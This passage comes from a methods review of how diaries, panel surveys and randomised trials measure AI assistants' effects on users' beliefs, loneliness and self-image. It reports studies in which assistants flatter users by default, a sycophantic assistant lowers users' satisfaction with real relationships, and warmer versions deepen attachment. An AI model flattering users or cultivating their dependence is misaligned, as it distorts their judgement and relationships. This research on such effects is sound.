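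### Deadlines as an alternative explanation

Suppose a student has a design project due on Wednesday afternoon. She works on it all day Tuesday, using AI far more than usual, and feels capable on Wednesday evening after handing it in. Her confidence followed heavy AI use, but she would have felt the same relief at finishing if the AI had been useless. Controlling for Tuesday's confidence doesn't solve this, because she didn't yet feel that relief on Tuesday.

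Modest deadline effects could produce the whole result. Suppose each student had two deadlines in the 14 days, and each deadline raised AI use by half a point the day before and confidence by half a point on the day itself. In within-student units, these increases are 0.61 and 0.59. An indicator for deadlines on 2 of 14 days has a variance of 2/14 × 12/14 = 0.12, so the deadlines would create an association of about 0.12 × 0.61 × 0.59 = 0.04, which matches the reported coefficient even if AI has no effect.

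Li and colleagues did not systematically record deadlines or examinations, and they describe their results as predictive associations rather than effects. Asking students about deadlines each evening could have let them rule out this explanation, but not all others. For example, a tutor's encouraging remark could have sent a student back to the AI on Tuesday and also kept her spirits up through Wednesday.

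AI use predicted later confidence more strongly among students who had reported more everyday hassles, such as time pressure, before the diary began. Li and colleagues suggest that help matters more to people under strain. But these students may also have had more deadlines, or found them more stressful, so the finding fits the other explanation equally well.

The study also had no ratings of the students' designs. Even if AI use raised their confidence, it may not have made them better designers. The items measuring AI use don't distinguish copying an AI's design from critically reworking it.

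### Written entries: how trust in an assistant forms

How much an assistant can change a user's beliefs presumably depends on how much the user trusts it. *Generative Confidants*, a University of Glasgow study, examined this trust in 24 people who already used generative AI for emotional support at least once a week (eight others dropped out). For two weeks, participants filled in an online form immediately or within a few hours after each such conversation. They wrote what the chat was about, why they had turned to an AI, what they had felt and thought, which aspects of the replies had influenced their trust, and why they had stopped. They could also paste in the chat itself. The researchers emailed reminders every two to four days, with a request for at least three entries.

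This produced 92 entries and 75 chat transcripts. The researchers then interviewed each participant for 25 to 75 minutes.

Researchers analyse diary text by attaching short labels, called codes, to passages and then grouping the codes into broader themes. In the Glasgow study, one researcher coded all the entries, starting with codes drawn from the text, and sorted these into categories from an earlier review of the subject where they fitted. After discussion with two colleagues, the codes became draft themes, which the researcher extended by coding the interviews. The team went through five versions of the themes before settling on one, and analysed the chat transcripts separately.

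Diary entries can show why a participant's trust in an AI changed. In one entry, a participant with the pseudonym Xiam felt somewhat unseen by the AI and suspected that the standing instructions Xiam had written for it were the cause. By the next entry, Xiam had changed the instructions and felt better understood. A five-point trust scale might have recorded this as a rise from 3 to 4, as though the AI had proved itself, and missed that Xiam had adjusted it until its replies felt right.

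Seventeen of the 24 described learning to shape the replies in this way. One liked the AI "because I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond". Eleven said they came to trust it by checking what it told them, for instance against a doctor's advice. Shaping and checking can lead to the same rating, but only checking gives a person reason to think the AI is right. Trust that comes from shaping the replies could grow as an assistant becomes more sycophantic.

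Twenty-one participants described themselves as in control of the conversation and said they judged the answers for themselves, but the transcripts complicate that account. The AI's messages averaged 266 words and the users' 38, and in 42 of the 75 chats the AI asked a personal question within its first three messages. This doesn't prove that the AI was in control, since a short instruction can steer a long reply. With only diaries and interviews, though, the researchers would have had nothing to compare the participants' claims with.

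### A month of medical decisions

Beliefs about other people can change along with beliefs about the assistant. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, followed 25 patients in China who expected to see a doctor several times within a month. Every day for four weeks, the patients recorded whether they had consulted a chatbot, a clinician or both, what they had asked, and how it had affected their decisions. When they had consulted both, they explained how they dealt with any conflict between the two. Of the 587 entries about consultations, 478 involved only a chatbot.

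Patients felt surer of their doctor's advice when the chatbot agreed with it, but when it disagreed, they weighed the two opinions and sometimes challenged the doctor. One woman's doctor recommended red-light and ozone therapy, and her chatbot told her that one seven-day round was enough and that more could cause damage. She decided to stop after one round, and her doctor later confirmed that the plan was workable. If researchers had only asked patients to rate their trust in doctors at the start and end of the month, the rises and falls might have averaged out to almost no change.

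Cao and colleagues analyzed each patient's entries in order, which let them describe changes over the month. In her 25th entry, a woman with kidney stones wrote that she had first taken the chatbot for a machine reciting rigid rules, but that talking to it now felt like talking to an old friend who understood her troubles. She contrasted it with doctors who talked down to her.

### Hindsight

In that entry, the woman gives her current opinion and recalls an earlier one. Researchers can check her memory against her diary entries from the first week, which they couldn't do with only an interview at the end of the month.

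The Glasgow account of how trust develops relies more heavily on memory. Its stages run from early scepticism, through learning to shape the replies, to habitual use and emotional closeness. All the participants were already regular users when the study began, so they described the early stages from memory, mostly in the interviews. The diaries averaged fewer than four entries per person, too few to trace the whole sequence. The entries also relied on memory, because participants described how they had felt before a chat only after it ended. Twenty-two reported that their mood had improved, but people who have just calmed down may well exaggerate how upset they were.

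Recruiting newcomers lets researchers record early changes as they happen, while experienced users can only recall them. In *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026), researchers asked 20 people to use Social.AI, a social network whose other members are all AI agents, every day for a week and to record their interactions, feelings and reflections. None had used it regularly before. The researchers wanted to see whether people develop social expectations of AI agents and how those expectations fail. However, a week is a short time for beliefs to settle, and the participants used the network because the researchers had asked them to.

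Retrospective diaries are at the other extreme. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI romantic partners, participants could spend a week after an interview writing about moments they chose from any point in the relationship. According to *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a companion paper, they worked on a personal online board with prompts and sentences to complete, and those still in a relationship could add screenshots of that week's conversations. The researchers had good reason not to ask for daily entries, since the decisive moments might have occurred months earlier. But apart from the screenshots, the entries are memories that people wrote down after talking about the same relationship for about an hour. Someone who has left an AI partner may remember the beginning quite differently from someone who is still attached to one.

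### Which moments people write about

If Marta writes only when something strikes her, her diary will include the evening when the assistant took her side against her brother but omit the twenty evenings when she used it for loan calculations. Some researchers ask for selective entries like these. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, participants used two chatbots, Woebot and Wysa, for two weeks each and recorded emotionally significant moments with screenshots and brief notes. Such entries are useful for studying how attachment to a chatbot feels, but they don't show what share of conversations were emotionally significant.

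Participants in *A pilot study of human–AI conversational interaction and its impact on loneliness* kept diaries about talking to ChatGPT. Many complained that it lacked personality or suddenly lost it. Some kept their diaries more regularly than others, which the researchers say made the data less consistent.

Researchers also choose which diaries to analyze. Cao and colleagues left out ten people whose entries were consistently too short or had too little to do with their health. This is reasonable in a study of rich accounts, but people whose beliefs the chatbot barely affected would have had little to write, so excluding thin diaries may make influence look more common than it was. The study also paid $1.50 for each entry about a consultation and nothing for days without one, which may partly explain why the patients recorded a consultation on 84% of days.

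### Coders' judgement and small numbers

Suppose a participant writes in her diary, "It agreed I've been too soft on my brother. Felt lighter." One coder might label this as relief, another as a changed belief about her brother, and a third as sycophancy. All three labels are reasonable, but a study of belief change would count the entry only if a coder chose the second.

One way to check for this is to have two people code the same entries separately and calculate how far they agree beyond chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

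κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of entries on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each coder finds a changed belief in 20% of entries, they will agree by chance on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5, meaning they achieved only half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

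Cao and colleagues had three people independently code 165 entries and resolve their disagreements in weekly meetings, before two of them coded the full set. The Glasgow team used reflexive thematic analysis, which treats the researcher's interpretation as part of the analysis rather than an error to remove. The coder kept a journal about how personal experience might affect the interpretation, and the team published the anonymised data and codebooks, so other researchers can recode the entries and see whether they find similar themes.

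Even perfect coding would not show how common a change is. In Glasgow, 11 of 24 people described growing habitual use or emotional closeness. Even if those 24 had been a random sample of users, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 65%. They were not random, because they had answered an advertisement and were comfortable reflecting on their experiences. The other 13 may also have felt the same but talked about something else.

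### Turning written beliefs into fixed questions

Researchers could give the same person both kinds of diary. A participant would write freely for two weeks, and the researchers would pick out a few beliefs about subjects she discusses with the assistant, such as "my brother is taking advantage of me". Every few days for the next two months, she would rate how strongly she holds each belief on a slider from 0 to 100. She would also rate some beliefs from her entries that she never brings up with the assistant, perhaps about a colleague or her health, so the researchers could see how much her answers drift anyway.

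Everyone would then rate different statements, so the researchers could compare how far each person's answers moved, but not Marta's 70 with Daniel's 70. They would also have to expect some movement back toward the middle, because people tend to write about a belief when they feel it most strongly. And if Marta had already made up her mind about her brother during the two weeks of free writing, the researchers would have introduced the sliders too late to record the change.

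## Panel surveys: the same people over months

Marta's views took from March to June to change, and few people will keep a diary that long. A panel is much less work for her because she only fills out a survey of perhaps fifteen minutes every few months.

The baseline survey records each person's starting point, along with facts that rarely change, such as education. Every later wave repeats the questions about assistant use and about beliefs or self-image. Most panels have two to six waves, according to Usami (2022) in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*.

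Questions about assistant use have to match the questions about beliefs. If researchers ask Marta how often she uses an assistant for anything, her answer will mix family advice with recipes, which won't change her opinion of her brother. They would do better to ask how often she has asked an assistant for advice about her family, and how fairly she thinks her brother treats her. With waves four months apart, questions about the past four months cover the whole year but are harder to answer from memory, while questions about the past week miss most of the year. As with the diary sliders, researchers can also ask about a belief that people rarely discuss with an assistant, for comparison.

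Like any repeated survey, a panel loses people between waves, and the questions themselves can alter the answers.

### The cross-lagged panel model

In a panel, psychologists usually test both directions, from assistant use to loneliness and from loneliness to assistant use, with a cross-lagged panel model. Usami cites a review of 270 articles in which researchers with two-way questions like this chose it more than 90% of the time. It has two equations:

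Yᵢₜ = aₜ + φ₁Yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + γ₁Xᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + eᵢₜ

Xᵢₜ = bₜ + φ₂Xᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + γ₂Yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + dᵢₜ

- Yᵢₜ is the loneliness of person i at wave t, and Xᵢₜ is how much that person uses an assistant for company.
- aₜ and bₜ let the averages shift from wave to wave.
- φ₁ and φ₂ describe how far people keep their position relative to others from one wave to the next.
- γ₁ is the expected difference in later loneliness between two people who were equally lonely at the previous wave but whose use differed by one unit.
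- γ₂ is the expected difference in later use between two people who used the assistant equally at the previous wave but whose loneliness differed by one unit.
- eᵢₜ and dᵢₜ are whatever the previous wave doesn't predict. They may be correlated, since a bad month can affect both.

Li and colleagues fitted similar equations to the design students' diaries, but they used deviations from each student's own average. Here Y and X are people's raw answers, and this difference causes many problems.

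### How the model finds effects that don't exist

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that the model goes wrong when people differ in lasting ways. People have their own usual levels of loneliness, for example, but the model treats differences between them only as carry-over from the previous wave, which fades as everyone drifts toward the same average. Its coefficients then mix lasting differences between people with changes within each person, and can even have the wrong sign.

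Suppose that assistant use and loneliness never affect each other. Each person has a usual level of both, and each survey measures that level plus a fluctuation that is gone by the next wave. Usual levels account for two thirds of the variance, which is realistic. In *Longitudinal associations between parent–child attachment and prosocial behaviour*, a study of adolescents, stable differences made up 65% to 71% of the variance in each trait. Suppose also that the usual levels correlate at 0.5, because people who are generally lonelier also generally use the assistant more.

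Loneliness at one wave then correlates at 2/3 with loneliness at any other wave. Use and loneliness correlate at 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3, whether researchers measure them at the same wave or at different ones. With both variables in SD units, the cross-lagged model gives

γ₁ = (1/3 − 2/3 × 1/3) / (1 − 1/3 × 1/3) = 0.125

The numerator is the correlation between use and later loneliness, minus the part explained by earlier loneliness. The denominator is the share of the variance in use that earlier loneliness doesn't account for.

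The true effect is zero, but with 500 people the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) would be about 0.035, so an estimate of 0.125 would look like very strong evidence of an effect. By the same arithmetic, γ₂ is also 0.125, so the researchers would report that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other when neither affects the other.

To see where the number comes from, suppose Marta and Daniel both report exactly average loneliness in March, but Marta uses an assistant for company far more than he does. Heavy users tend to be lonelier in general, so Marta is probably less lonely than usual that month and Daniel more so. By July both are back to their usual levels and Marta is lonelier than Daniel. In the model, this difference appears as an effect of her use in March.

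This happens with real data too. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* tested random pairs of moderately correlated variables from a large longitudinal study and found significant "effects" in 98% of them. The median effect was larger than the median published effect. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* (Lucas, 2023) reached a similar conclusion with simulated data and found that the model can also underestimate real effects.

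### Adding each person's usual level

The remedy that Hamaker and colleagues proposed is the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It first splits every answer into three parts:

Yᵢₜ = mₜ + Kᵢ + Y′ᵢₜ

Xᵢₜ = nₜ + Hᵢ + X′ᵢₜ

- mₜ and nₜ are everyone's averages at wave t.
- Kᵢ and Hᵢ, the random intercepts, are how far person i's usual loneliness and usual use lie from those averages. They may be correlated with each other.
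- Y′ᵢₜ and X′ᵢₜ are how far the person is from her own expected level at wave t.

The cross-lagged equations then apply only to the deviations:

Y′ᵢₜ = φ₁Y′ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + γ₁X′ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + eᵢₜ

X′ᵢₜ = φ₂X′ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + γ₂Y′ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + dᵢₜ

γ₁ now describes change within a person. If Marta uses the assistant more than she usually does, is she lonelier than usual at the next wave?

In the invented case this model gives the right answer, zero, and it needs the third wave to do so.

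| | Invented data | Cross-lagged model | Random-intercept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness with loneliness one wave later | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Loneliness with loneliness two waves later | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Use with loneliness one wave later | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Use with loneliness two waves later | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Effect of use on later loneliness (γ₁) | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |

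The correlations here don't shrink as the gap between waves grows, as they would if differences between people only carried over from one wave to the next. The random-intercept model therefore attributes them to people's usual levels, which leaves nothing for γ₁ to explain. With two waves there is only one gap, and both models would fit the data perfectly.

Zihao Cao (2026), in *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model*, proves that three waves are enough if the coefficients stay the same throughout and no pattern of deviations carries over in full from each wave to the next. The second condition matters because a change that never fades looks exactly like a difference that was always there. This is a problem for researchers who suspect that assistants change people permanently.

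The random-intercept model also gives less precise estimates. The 2017 tutorial *A better cross-lagged panel model, from Hamaker et al. (2015)* fits both models to three waves of data on antisocial behaviour and reading in 405 children. The random-intercept model fits clearly better, but the standard error for the path from antisocial behaviour at the first wave to reading at the second rises from 0.025 to 0.079, so an effect would have to be about three times as large to reach statistical significance. A fourth wave helps. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year*, which has four waves, cites a warning that estimates from small samples are unstable with fewer than four.

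Researchers have already used the model to study beliefs. *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?* examines whether loneliness and conspiracy beliefs influence each other over time, and uses random intercepts because both are partly lasting traits. The same design would work with assistant use in place of loneliness.

### Objections to the random-intercept model

Random intercepts remove only stable differences between people. Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models*, simulated pairs of variables that both depended on temporary states that can last from one wave to the next, such as a depressive spell. Fitting the model produced spurious effects of one variable on the other. When they reanalysed data on self-esteem and problematic eating in 1,856 Dutch teenagers, they obtained negative, positive and null effects. They advise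 researchers to check any result with another method, such as scores centred on each person's mean.

Estimates of people's usual levels can be artefacts. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2024) worked out when an unmeasured cause that changes over time will appear in the results as a stable difference between people, in *A note on the occurrence of the illusory between-person component*.

Some methodologists prefer to measure confounders and adjust for them. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* argues that this is often a reasonable alternative to random intercepts. In *A comparison of different approaches for estimating cross-lagged effects*, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2022) found in simulations that unmeasured confounding biases the plain cross-lagged model, but that models with random intercepts are also biased when the data don't follow the pattern they assume. Adjustment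 requires researchers to know in advance why some people take to assistants and others don't. Because researchers know little about this so far, random intercepts are the safer default for studies of assistants, preferably with results from both approaches reported.

Another objection, which matters more for assistants than for most topics, is that the model includes effects from before the baseline in a person's usual level. If two years of talking to a companion app had already made Marta lonelier by then, her added loneliness would be counted this way.

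The timing of effects is also uncertain. In *Can Cross-Lagged Panel Modeling Be Relied on to Establish Cross-Lagged Effects?*, Muthén and Asparouhov (2024) list six models that always fit three waves of data equally well. In some, one variable affects the other a wave later, while in another, all influence between them occurs within the same wave. Muthén and Asparouhov conclude that panel data often support a direction of influence but seldom establish its timing.

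### Loneliness and chatbots over a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults from the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times in 12 months to study whether using AI for companionship predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts that use. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. Participants' average age was 40, and half lived in the UK.

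At each wave, people reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes over the past four months, including asking for advice on life decisions and seeking company. They answered one question about how emotionally isolated they had felt from other people over the same period, and completed a broader scale of social connection. They also reported major life events, such as moving, breaking up, starting a steady relationship or becoming a parent.

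Between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use at each wave, and the average frequency hardly changed over the year. The evidence about the effects of social use comes largely from a minority whose use went up or down.

| | Emotional isolation (one question) | Social connection (broader scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Did feeling lonelier predict more social use four months later? | Yes | Yes |
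| Did more social use predict feeling lonelier four months later? | Yes | Not significantly |

Evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots is more consistent than evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

Life events don't seem to explain the pattern, since people who had been through one did not go on to use chatbots more. But a list of events can miss gradual changes. Someone who slowly loses touch with her friends might start talking to a chatbot in spring and feel isolated by autumn without having any event to report.

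### Choosing outcomes and intervals

Social use predicted isolation but not connection. Dunn suggests in *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* (2026), an article from the Association for Psychological Science, that this is because feelings of isolation change easily while social connection is closer to a stable trait. Dunn says of chatbot use, "We wouldn't necessarily expect it to reshape our whole self-image."

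This is plausible, but the two results may not differ. If the estimates were 0.06 for isolation and 0.03 for connection, each with a standard error of 0.025, only the estimate for isolation would be statistically significant. But the difference between them, 0.03, would have a standard error of about 0.035 if their errors were independent, so it could easily be due to chance. The two measures also differ in both subject and length. A scale with several questions about emotional isolation would show which of these made the difference.

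For a study of self-image, Dunn's explanation is another reason to ask about something specific, such as Marta's confidence with money. Researchers should still include a stable measure, because a lasting change in it would matter more. They should decide beforehand which of the two is the main outcome, or they will be tempted to emphasise whichever one changed.

The interval between surveys is just as hard to choose. If a period of heavy use makes people feel isolated and half of that feeling fades each month, only about 6% remains after four months. A panel surveyed every four months would probably miss the effect. Coefficients also depend on the interval, so researchers can't directly compare a four-month estimate with a six-month one.

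A badly chosen interval between surveys can reverse a result. Suppose extra use makes people lonelier at once, and the loneliness passes as soon as use returns to normal. Marta's use and loneliness both rise in July and fall back by November. A researcher who relates each change in loneliness to the previous change in use will find that loneliness fell after use rose, and may conclude that chatbots reduce loneliness. *Reciprocal relationships, reverse causality, and temporal ordering*, a set of lecture slides, cites a result by Vaisey and Miles (2019) for a simple case of this mistake, in which the estimate is minus half the true effect. Researchers who don't know how quickly an effect appears could survey random subgroups at different intervals.

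### Six months of ChatGPT use in Japan

Folk and Dunn counted advice and companionship together as social use. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months and separated seven purposes: conversation, questions, advice, writing, programming, organising data and translation.

The study used a latent change model, which treats each person's change between surveys as a variable, so researchers can test whether changes in one thing go with changes in another. The study also tested whether loneliness linked ChatGPT use to well-being. This indirect association is calculated by multiplying the association between use and loneliness by the association between loneliness and well-being. For example, if people who seek advice one SD more are 0.2 SD lonelier, and people who are one SD lonelier have 0.4 SD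 lower well-being, the indirect association is 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08 SD.

At a single point in time, people who asked ChatGPT more questions or sought more advice from it were lonelier, and this loneliness was associated with lower well-being. Over the six months, the indirect association between ChatGPT use and well-being disappeared. The study suggests that the effects may be short-lived. But the follow-up also raises a possibility that a single survey could not have raised, which is that there was no effect at all. The same pattern would appear if lonely people simply asked ChatGPT for more advice.

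Programming was the exception. It was associated with declining well-being over time, and loneliness did not explain the association. People who program with ChatGPT may have stressful jobs. The result could also be due to chance, since the study tested seven purposes.

### Judgement with the AI and without it

Many beliefs, unlike loneliness and well-being, have right answers, so researchers can test whether an assistant has made people better at judging what is true. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) held test sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4. Of the 105 people they recruited, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, which left 67.

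Each session had three stages:

1. Participants judged four news items on their own. Each item was a headline with a picture, and two of the four were fake.
2. They discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, for up to nine rounds each, and judged them again. The chatbot looked up evidence and argued for the correct answer.
3. They judged new items without the chatbot.

Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on average with the chatbot. We can infer little from this about what people learned, because they had just heard a well-supported argument for the right answer. The other two stages measured what they could do alone, and the results were worse. In the third stage, accuracy was 15.3 points lower at week 4 than at week 0, almost entirely because people missed more fakes.

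Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may damage people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term, but their first-stage results support this only weakly. They acknowledge that judgements at the start of a session, two weeks after the last conversation, test lasting skill better than judgements right after the conversations. Accuracy at the start of a session fell by 6.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so it may not have changed at all. The steeper fall right after the conversations could reflect tiredness, or a habit of relying on the chatbot that wears off between sessions.

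The study also had no group that took the tests without a chatbot. The researchers divided 49 news items among the sessions, so the fakes at week 4 may have been harder to spot. People may also have grown bored with the task.

The study supports a more modest conclusion, that a month of persuasive, accurate help produced no measurable gain in unaided skill. Some participants believed they had improved. Eighteen of the 67 initially doubted the chatbot's help but came to trust it, and one of them said at week 4 that it had taught them to identify true information. A panel survey that measured only self-efficacy could have counted such beliefs as progress.

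### News and model updates between waves

*Identifying Unmeasured Confounders in Panel Causal Models* (2025) points out that even panel models that remove stable differences between people remain vulnerable to outside shocks and to changes in the information people receive.

If a news story makes everyone half a point more favourable to a basic income, the average mₜ rises by half a point and γ₁ does not change. But an event can bias γ₁ if it affects some people's use and beliefs at different times. Suppose a company announces in March that it will cut jobs in the summer. Its employees spend the spring asking an assistant about careers more than usual. By July many have lost their jobs and support a basic income. In the data, unusually heavy use came before a change of belief, just as a deadline could put heavy AI use before a rise in confidence in the design students' diaries.

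Model updates are a different problem because they change the supposed cause. Between two waves, a company may replace the model behind its assistant, or make it warmer or less inclined to agree. If Marta reports using her assistant three evenings a week in both March and July, the panel records no change in use, even if the assistant began flattering her in May. Any γ₁ estimated over the whole year is an average across different versions of the assistant. If everyone in the panel uses the same assistant, they all receive the update at once, so researchers can't separate its effect from the effects of anything else that happened that month.

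If each wave asked which assistant and version people use, researchers could compare users of an updated assistant with users of one that stayed the same. This comparison would be of limited use because people choose their assistants, and those who stay after an update they dislike probably differ from those who leave.

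## Experiments that assign people to an assistant for days or weeks

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign some people to a flattering version of an assistant and others to a plain one. If the groups' beliefs later differ by more than chance would explain, and the same kinds of people are still answering in both groups, the assigned version caused the difference.

### What researchers can assign

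| What the lottery decides | Possible groups | A question it answers, for people like Marta |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's behaviour | Sycophantic or neutral | Does flattery change how people see a relative? |
| Its memory | Remembers earlier chats or starts afresh | Does it matter that the assistant knows their history? |
| The topic | Family or something impersonal | Does talking about the relative change how they see him? |
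| Access | An assistant or none | Would they think differently without one? |

Only the last row addresses what Marta would have thought in June without her assistant. The first row is more useful to a company, which can change how its assistant replies but won't withdraw it.

Researchers can randomly assign people to more than one condition at once. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They were randomly assigned to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked, and separately to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an expressive one. This made nine groups of roughly 109 people each, but the researchers can also compare larger groups. About a third of the participants, or 327, had personal conversations,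 and they can be compared with the third who had non-personal ones because both thirds contained a similar mix of text and voice.

### Estimating the effect

Fréget, Reshef and Senik published the equation for their French trial before they had its results, in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026):

Yᵢ₂ = α + βTᵢ + γYᵢ₁ + θXᵢ + eᵢ

- Yᵢ₂ is person i's answer at the end, say their life satisfaction.
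- Tᵢ is 1 if the lottery told the person to use the assistant and 0 if it did not.
- Yᵢ₁ is the person's answer to the same question at the start.
- Xᵢ stands for facts such as age, gender and education.
- β is the effect of the assignment.
- eᵢ is whatever the rest doesn't predict.

Adjusting for participants' starting answers corrects for chance differences between the randomly assigned groups. Suppose the assistant group starts at 52 on a 100-point scale and the control group at 50, and they end at 57 and 53. The difference at the end is 4 points, but part of that comes from the 2-point difference at the start. Comparing the groups' gains (5 and 3) gives 2 points, which corrects too much, because people who start unusually high tend to drift back. If γ is 0.6, so that 60% of an initial difference usually remains, the estimate is 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 points.

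Tᵢ records the group each person was randomly assigned to, whatever they then did. If Marta was assigned to daily chats and never opened the app, she still counts in the assistant group. Researchers call the difference between the groups as assigned an intention-to-treat effect. It understates the chats' effect on people who actually have them, but dropping the people who ignored their instructions would undo the random assignment, since people who follow instructions differ from those who don't.

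### One conversation and a later survey

The shortest trials consist of one conversation and a second survey some weeks later. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed GPT-4 to argue for a participant's own view on an issue such as housing or immigration, to argue against it, or to talk about something non-political. People's confidence in their views was still lower up to 21 days later, and the researchers found no sign that the conversations could raise it.

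The non-political chat serves as a control because confidence can drop for reasons other than the counterarguments. A person who answers the same question twice may think harder the second time, or may have read the news in between. If confidence falls from 70 to 64 over three weeks among people who heard counterarguments, and from 70 to 68 among those who chatted about films, the counterarguments account for 4 of the 6 points.

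### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one, or no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o and differed only in how they responded to the participant's views. Because models tend to flatter by default, the researchers used a second pass to delete any leftover approval from the neutral assistant's replies.

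| Outcome, sycophantic compared with neutral | Difference in SD units | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 lower | 0.022 |
| Time spent with others | 0.03 lower | 0.719 |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | 0.295 |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | 0.861 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | 0.263 |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 higher | 0.080 |

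The drop in social satisfaction is 0.19 points on a seven-point scale (5.51 against 5.70), equivalent to about one person in five answering one step lower. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. They also found that people with the sycophantic assistant became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between their inclination to ask the assistant and their inclination to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

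The results on self-image are harder to interpret. Three weeks of conversations did not clearly raise people's ratings of themselves, though a rise seemed likely because Rathje and colleagues had found that even brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot raised self-ratings against the average person. Perhaps the effect wears off quickly, or perhaps it depends on the subject, since Ibrahim's participants discussed personal dilemmas and one of Rathje's experiments was about gun control. The two self-rating results in the table are compatible, as a small rise of 0.1 SD would fit both. Judging by the p-values, the plausible ranges are about −0.05 to 0.17 SD for comparisons with the average person and about −0.01 to 0.23 SD for comparisons with people one knows.

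After one conversation in a separate experiment, people said the sycophantic assistant gave them more confidence and clarity than the neutral one did (0.39 SD). But over the three weeks, people using the two versions were about equally certain of their perspectives.

### Stronger doses and repeated ones

A trial that compares only two levels of friendliness in an assistant can miss effects at the levels between them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector to build five versions of one assistant, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. A steering vector is a pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The researchers multiplied the vector by values from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 leaving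 the model unchanged. A written instruction would have been simpler, but participants can talk an assistant out of its instructions. Xiam in the Glasgow diaries reshaped an AI this way.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version of the assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to discuss either emotional topics or British policy and, separately, to use an assistant that did or did not remember earlier chats. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the final survey a month later.

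Attachment to the assistant peaked at a warmth multiplier of about 0.5 and was lower for the warmest version. Testing only the two extremes would have underestimated how much attachment a moderately warm assistant can produce. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28 on the same scale.

The friendlier versions also lost much of their advantage in engagement. After the first conversation, people found them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the lead was 4 points. People also grew sadder at the end of each week's conversations, especially with the friendlier versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the assistant more while liking it less, and 23% of participants showed that combination. That is close to the 25% expected if wanting and liking each rose or fell by the toss of a coin.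 The comparison between the randomised groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the combination.

Four weeks with a friendlier version of the assistant raised people's agreement that AI systems are really conscious by 4.9 points out of 100, compared with a colder version. After a single conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and not significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that it takes repeated conversations to change beliefs about AI in general. However, people in the four-week trial answered shortly after their last conversation, while those in the single-conversation trial answered a month after theirs, when any effect may have faded. A group with one conversation on the final day would have shown whether repetition or recency made the difference.

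The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on wellbeing. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so any average effect over those four weeks was tiny.

Memory had little effect in that trial, apart from making the assistant seem somewhat more like a friend and more conscious. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) focused on memory in *Tailored to you*. Their 992 participants talked with an assistant about relationships for 15–20 minutes on each of five days. One group's assistant received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third's received no information about them. Participants' views of how competent, useful and close the assistant was changed more with repeated use than with personalisation, although personalisation did affect how they shared information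 and took advice.

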